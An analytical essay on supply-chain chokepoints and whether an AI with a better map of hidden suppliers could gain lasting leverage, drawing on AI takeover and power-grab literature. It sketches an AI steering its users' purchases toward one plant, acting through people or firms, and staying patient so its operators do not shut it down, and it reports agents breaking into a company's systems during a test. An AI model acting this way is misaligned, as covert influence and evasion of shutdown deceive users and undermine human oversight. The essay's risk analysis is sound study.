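Market share does not explain the difference between gallium and magnets, since China's share of gallium was at least as high. Factories use little gallium, so it is easy to store and to ship through another country. Magnets go into nearly every car, and many manufacturers had only a few weeks' supply, while a new magnet plant takes years to build. In July 2025 the US government bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, but the company's large new magnet factory was not due to open until 2028.

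Japan and China could find these chokepoints in ordinary trade statistics, without a detailed map of supply chains. Export licensing then gave China more detailed information. Companies that applied for rare-earth licences in 2025 complained that Chinese officials wanted details of their production and customers, and photographs of their products. Most chipmakers had withheld their customers' names from the US Commerce Department in 2021, but a magnet buyer that withheld theirs risked getting no magnets. How much China has done with the information is not publicly known, but a ministry that collects such forms for several years could identify which foreign factories would stop first if supplies were cut.

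## Would an AI with a better map hold a positional advantage?

Companies that apply for Chinese export licences have to tell the ministry what they depend on. An AI might work out the same thing from scattered records without asking anybody. The case for thinking that this would give the AI, or whoever runs it, lasting leverage has five steps:

1. Hubs govern output, so the loss of one can stop production worth far more than the hub's own sales.
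2. Human planners miss many hubs.
3. An AI could find them sooner.
4. Finding a hub lets the AI or its operator gain a position there, such as a reserved share of its output or a stake in its owner.
5. The position lasts long enough to be useful.

The result would be a positional advantage, which comes from an actor's place in a network rather than its size or wealth. All the steps have to hold for the same hub. ASML, for example, satisfies the first and last, but its position is already widely known.

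### Who has argued something similar

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. The most ambitious related argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to be far better than people at strategic planning, among other skills, but his argument does not depend on supply chains.

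Later writers have added other parts of the argument. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that a few officials with exclusive access to superhuman strategic planning could use it to gather power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes a company whose AI systems gather enough wealth and resources to take over other centres of power. In *Takeover Not Required*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AIs to end up controlling important parts of the economy without any hostile act. These arguments concern AI and power in general, and hidden suppliers are at most one way in which such power might grow.

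Writers on economic warfare start from the hubs instead. In *Operationalizing Economic Statecraft*, Kellogg (2026) claims that supply chains could decide the next major American war "long before the first shot is fired". Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence covers states that already have authority over a hub, so it begins at the fourth step.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) draws a historical parallel with Portugal, a small country that used better ships and guns to control sea routes in Asia. Portugal took Malacca in 1511 and held it until 1641, and took Hormuz in 1515 and held it until 1622. Every merchant in the region already knew where these ports were, so Portugal's advantage was its ability to hold them. The precedent therefore supports the last two steps but provides little evidence about the value of a better map.

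A positional advantage also falls well short of a decisive one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which control of a chip plant would not do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists non-violent routes to a decisive advantage as an open research question. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale suggests asking what materials a route needs, how long the actor must control the AI, and what could counter it. Supply hubs do badly on all three. The actor needs money or legal authority, qualification and contracts take months or years, and buyers can respond with stocks and second sources. Control of a hub more plausibly gives ordinary leverage, which can still do a lot of harm.

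### How far the first three steps hold

Disrupting a hub reduces output for a while. The losses in the simulation of Hungary's economy would last only until other firms found replacements. Matisek writes in *China-Proofing the American Industrial Base* that pressure on hard-to-replace stages of production usually causes delays and shortages, and rarely a collapse. A delay of a few months matters a great deal to a company whose rivals are still producing, or to a state in a short war. An AI pursuing its own aims would gain little from a temporary shortage unless somebody made a concession to end it.

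The American survey of mature chips showed that companies miss many of their dependencies. It is harder to establish what governments miss. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and compares them with 117 policy documents from governments, the EU and the OECD. The documents tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and omit materials, packaging and networking hardware. But a ministry may know more than it puts in a published strategy, so the comparison is better evidence of what governments discuss publicly than of what they know.

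The third step has the least evidence. An AI may not need a complete map, since Mungo and colleagues suggest that a few key links may be enough for a good estimate of a firm's importance. The chip-industry network that Köse and colleagues extracted from company websites shows supply links shrinking during the 2021 shortage and Nvidia moving to the centre as demand for AI grew. This is a useful check on the method, but both events were already common knowledge when they built the network. There seems to be no public case of an AI identifying an unknown hub that later failed.

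The three possible holders probably differ more in their access to data than in their intelligence. A company has its own purchasing records and whatever its suppliers tell it. A state has tax and customs records and can compel answers. An AI acting for itself would have public sources and any files its users had opened to it. If hundreds of companies let the same AI system manage their purchasing, that system could see more of the network than any one of them.

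China may already see more than these methods would reveal. In *Altana CEO warns of China's digital supply chain dominance* (Browne, 2026), Evan Smith, chief executive of the supply-chain mapping company Altana, says Beijing's state-supported logistics platform lets it "see what's going to Lockheed", the American arms maker, and divert goods. Smith sells a competing service, so he has an interest in raising the alarm. *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) makes the milder claim that such platforms make it easier for a hostile state to use the flow of goods as a weapon. It is a checklist for officials and contains no data, so how far China has done this remains unclear.

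### Six ways to gain a position

| Route | Company using an AI | State using an AI | AI pursuing its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Reserve a plant's output by contract | Place defence orders, buy with allies | Influence what its users order |
| Stockholding | Hold more of the critical part | Keep a national reserve | Persuade users to hold it |
| Investment | Finance a second line, with first call on it | Subsidise plants, guarantee prices | Needs a person or firm to invest |
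| Ownership | Buy the plant | Nationalise it, or block its sale | Needs a person or firm to own it |
| Bargaining | Get priority or a lower price | Seek trade or political concessions | Advise or persuade negotiators |
| Law | Enforce contracts and patents | License or ban exports | No legal rights of its own |

A state has the most options, but only where it has authority. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, and factories and operations located there to one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while four are located in the country. Hosting a head office or a factory does not by itself give a government control, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia.

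A better map may help a state most after it has imposed a restriction. CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* warns that if the state can't see individual transactions, the targeted country can get around controls with shell companies, false labels and shipments through third countries. Some antimony got past China's sales ban in this way. An AI that traced such shipments could make a known chokepoint more effective without discovering a new one.

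A company might be tempted to buy the hub before anyone else recognises its value. Suppose the invented microcontroller plant makes only the 750,000 chips a year that three carmakers buy for $3.75 million. American law generally requires buyers to notify the antitrust agencies only of deals worth well over $100 million, so an American company could probably buy the plant without a review. Each carmaker would lose $140 million if the new owner cut it off, so in theory the owner could demand up to $420 million from the three.

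The owner could make that demand only once, because the carmakers would then share the cost of a second production line. That line would cost $6 million a year, or $8 a chip, so the owner could not keep its price above about $13, and its extra income would be at most $6 million a year. Existing contracts might also prevent the first demand, and competition authorities can investigate a seller after a purchase even if they did not review the purchase.

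An AI pursuing its own aims cannot own shares or sign contracts, so it would need people or companies to act for it. They might do so without noticing. If three competing manufacturers ask the same AI system to recommend a supplier, it could steer them all to one plant. This could also happen by accident, because the system may sensibly recommend the same supplier to each buyer. Supply would then concentrate through the same kind of separate, reasonable choices that led Toyota's and Honda's suppliers to Naka.

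### What a warning is worth

A map helps a company see where its production is vulnerable, but estimating when a failure will occur takes a forecast. In the running example, the microcontroller plant is out for 20 weeks and the carmaker has 6 weeks of stock, so the carmaker loses 14 weeks of production, each worth $10 million in profit.

Suppose an AI warns the carmaker three weeks before the plant stops. If the plant has enough finished chips to double its deliveries to the carmaker, the carmaker can buy three more weeks of stock. This shortens the carmaker's stoppage from 14 weeks to 11, saving $30 million for $75,000 worth of chips. But if both rivals receive the same warning, all three will compete for those 15,000 extra chips. With equal shares, each gains one week of stock and stops for 13 weeks.

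| Preparation | Stoppage | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 weeks | $140 million |
| Three weeks' warning, shared with two rivals | 13 weeks | $130 million |
| Three weeks' warning for one carmaker alone | 11 weeks | $110 million |
| 14 more weeks of stock, bought over the previous year | None | None |
| Second source, qualified a year earlier | None | None |

The last two measures work without a forecast. Fourteen more weeks of stock is 70,000 chips, which cost $350,000 to buy and perhaps $35,000 a year to finance and store. The carmaker needs to know which chip to stock, but not when the plant will fail. A second source that can make 5,000 chips a week costs far more, but it also protects the carmaker if the outage lasts 40 weeks or the plant's owner refuses to sell. Forecasts are more useful for inputs that are hard to store, such as helium, and for changes in demand like those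 of 2020.

A carmaker could also try to profit from its rivals' stoppage by paying for a second line and keeping it to itself. That would cost $3.2 million a year more than the expected loss it prevents. Since the plant fails in one year out of 50, the carmaker would have to earn an extra $160 million during the stoppage to break even, or about $2,300 on each of the 70,000 cars it builds in those 14 weeks. That would more than double its usual profit per car. Car prices rose sharply in the 2021 shortage, so this is conceivable, but the advantage would end when the plant reopened.

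### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI this kind of power. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

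Their account fits the fourth step well. A smarter AI would not make a chip plant's qualification tests run faster or force its owner to sell. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same theme, Narayanan also distinguishes computational, intrinsic and knowledge limits. In supply chains, being unable to predict the date of the next earthquake would be an intrinsic limit, and not knowing how long a competitor would need to copy a part would be a knowledge limit.

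Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people only in relatively few tasks, such as chess, where a great deal of computation is decisive. Finding a shared plant among millions of records may be one of these tasks if the records exist, so their argument does little to weaken the third step.

They also predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls these predictions already false or soon to be. The Forecasting Research Institute found in October 2025 that the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best language models, but the trend in its data suggested that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Catching up would not refute the prediction, which concerns a clear lead over teams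 that can also use such tools.

Persuasion matters for the bargaining route, and newer evidence on it goes against Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These results may not carry over to a plant owner, who would be signing away the company's output rather than a small donation, and would have lawyers and months to think about it.

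AI planning has improved quickly on tests. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI scored about 0.5 percent in March 2026 and 62.7 percent in September under its standard conditions. But a game gives quick feedback and lets a player try again, while a company that chooses the wrong second source may not find out for a year.

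### Private facts and rival maps

Many of the most useful facts about a hub are in private files that an outside AI normally can't read. In August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so an AI can sometimes gain access to private files.

A state can get such facts legally. President Trump's executive order of 20 July 2026, *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (White House, 2026), requires the Department of War to make contractors at every tier submit a bill of materials that traces each part back to its raw materials. The department must then map bottlenecks and single points of failure, and may use AI to do so. The order allows 180 days for guidance and another 90 for regulations, so the requirement may not take effect until spring 2027.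 It covers only acquisitions that the department links to national security. Like the earlier chip surveys, it is also limited because contractors can't report suppliers they don't know about.

Even a good map would give little advantage if competitors could make the same one. Köse and colleagues worked from public web pages, so other researchers could repeat their work cheaply. *AI as Normal Technology* implies the same conclusion, because human planners would have AI tools too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead, not just one, and that competitors could keep up by training their own systems on the leading model's answers or by stealing the model.

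Even a short lead in mapping is valuable if only one buyer can get the contract or the plant. A company that finds a hub three months before its rivals could use that time to reserve all of the plant's spare capacity. But if qualifying a second source takes a year, its rivals would begin their own tests before it had finished. A lead is therefore worth most for securing contracts and ownership, and much less for building stocks and qualifying second sources.

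States start with different records, so better AI would not make them equal. A government with tax data on every transaction in its economy can see domestic hubs that foreigners cannot. But it would see little of the foreign plants that its own factories depend on, where the danger of coercion is greatest.

### Control and secrecy

An AI that finds a hub doesn't gain control of it, which stays with the owner and the government where the plant stands. This is a strong objection to the idea of a positional advantage when the hub is well known. It is weaker when the hub is a small specialist firm whose owner has never realised how many industries depend on it, because that owner might sell a long-term option on the firm's output cheaply. Even so, a surprisingly generous offer, or several offers at once, would make a sensible owner ask why, and the price would rise.

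Using a positional advantage also reveals it and can weaken it. Restrictions encourage stockpiling, substitution and subsidies for new plants, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and these responses shorten the delays that made the position powerful. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations that overusing such leverage could erode the basis of American power.

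How long the advantage lasts after its first use depends on the part. Matisek writes that qualifying new sources of some chipmaking inputs can take more than a year, as the neon shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed in 2022. Chip plants kept running on stocks and other sources of neon, so a long qualification time does not always mean a long stoppage. For a part with no stocks and no substitute, a year of leverage could be enough for a state that wants one concession. It would be much less useful to a company, which will want to sell to the same customers again.

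A holder of this advantage could avoid exposure by making no threats. A carmaker that quietly gets priority at a plant benefits in the next shortage, and its competitors may never learn why its chips arrived first. An AI pursuing its own aims would have even more reason to be patient, since discovery could lead its operators to shut it down. But the companies acting for it would leave records of orders, payments and share ownership, which auditors could examine with AI of their own.

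### The hubs behind AI

An AI that looked for other people's hubs would itself depend on some of the most concentrated supply chains in the world. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl index to measure concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain. American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18 (1,800 on the agencies' scale). Cloud computing and the use of AI models are below this line, but concentration rises steeply upstream, towards chips and refined minerals. Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law can't reach the upstream layers because they are under foreign or state control.

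In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that a superintelligent AI would still need ASML's machines, chip plants that cost $20 billion to $40 billion, and the practical skills of the people who run them. He thinks no clever design could avoid these needs. That is probably too strong for the long run, since human engineers developed all of these things, but it holds over a few years, because intelligence alone would not greatly shorten the time needed to build a chip plant or train its staff.

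This dependence would restrain an AI only slowly, because a data centre keeps running for years on the chips it has. Losing access to TSMC would stop an AI from expanding long before it stopped the AI from operating. Electricity, maintenance and the data centre's owner are more immediate constraints, but they are local and much less concentrated, so an AI with copies in several countries would be harder to cut off.

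When a state or company threatens to cut off supply, its dependence on other hubs weakens the threat because the target may be able to make one of its own. The United States hosts many of the leading firms in chip design, software and cloud services but relies on Asia for much of its chipmaking, memory and packaging. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* therefore advises against speaking of supremacy, since a country that controls one bottleneck still depends on others. Financial ties can also weaken a threat. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. A chip supplier that owns part of its customer would damage its own investment by cutting the customer off.

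### Better maps in defenders' hands

A buyer that discovers a hidden hub can often protect itself for less than anyone else would have to spend to exploit the hub. In the running example, $35,000 a year pays for enough stock to cover the whole 20-week outage, whereas a hostile owner would first have to buy the plant. A shared map could also help the three carmakers find one another and split the cost of a second line. So if maps improve for everyone, the number of hidden hubs should fall.

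Defenders still have to decide which hubs to deal with first. Bromley and colleagues argue that officials cannot tell from a list of bottlenecks which ones matter most, how likely a rival is to exploit them, or how cheaply they could reduce the dependence. They recommend that officials map where production takes place, assess the states that might use it as a weapon and the weaker states that others might coerce, and then estimate how well the market could adapt. An AI might speed up the mapping and the market estimates. Judging another government's motives is closer to geopolitical forecasting, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have no great edge.

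The map also creates a risk, because a database of every contractor's weakest suppliers would be very useful to an adversary. The White House order lets the department share bills of materials with outside contractors who advise it, provided they protect the information.

The same order requires contractors to qualify another source for material from suppliers under the influence of hostile states. Those that fail to do so could lose their contracts. But the order makes an exception where no alternative exists, and does not require a second source for a part that comes from a single American or allied plant. Contractors will presumably replace the suppliers that are easiest to replace. The sole sources will remain, and by then the government and anyone who obtains its map will know which they are.
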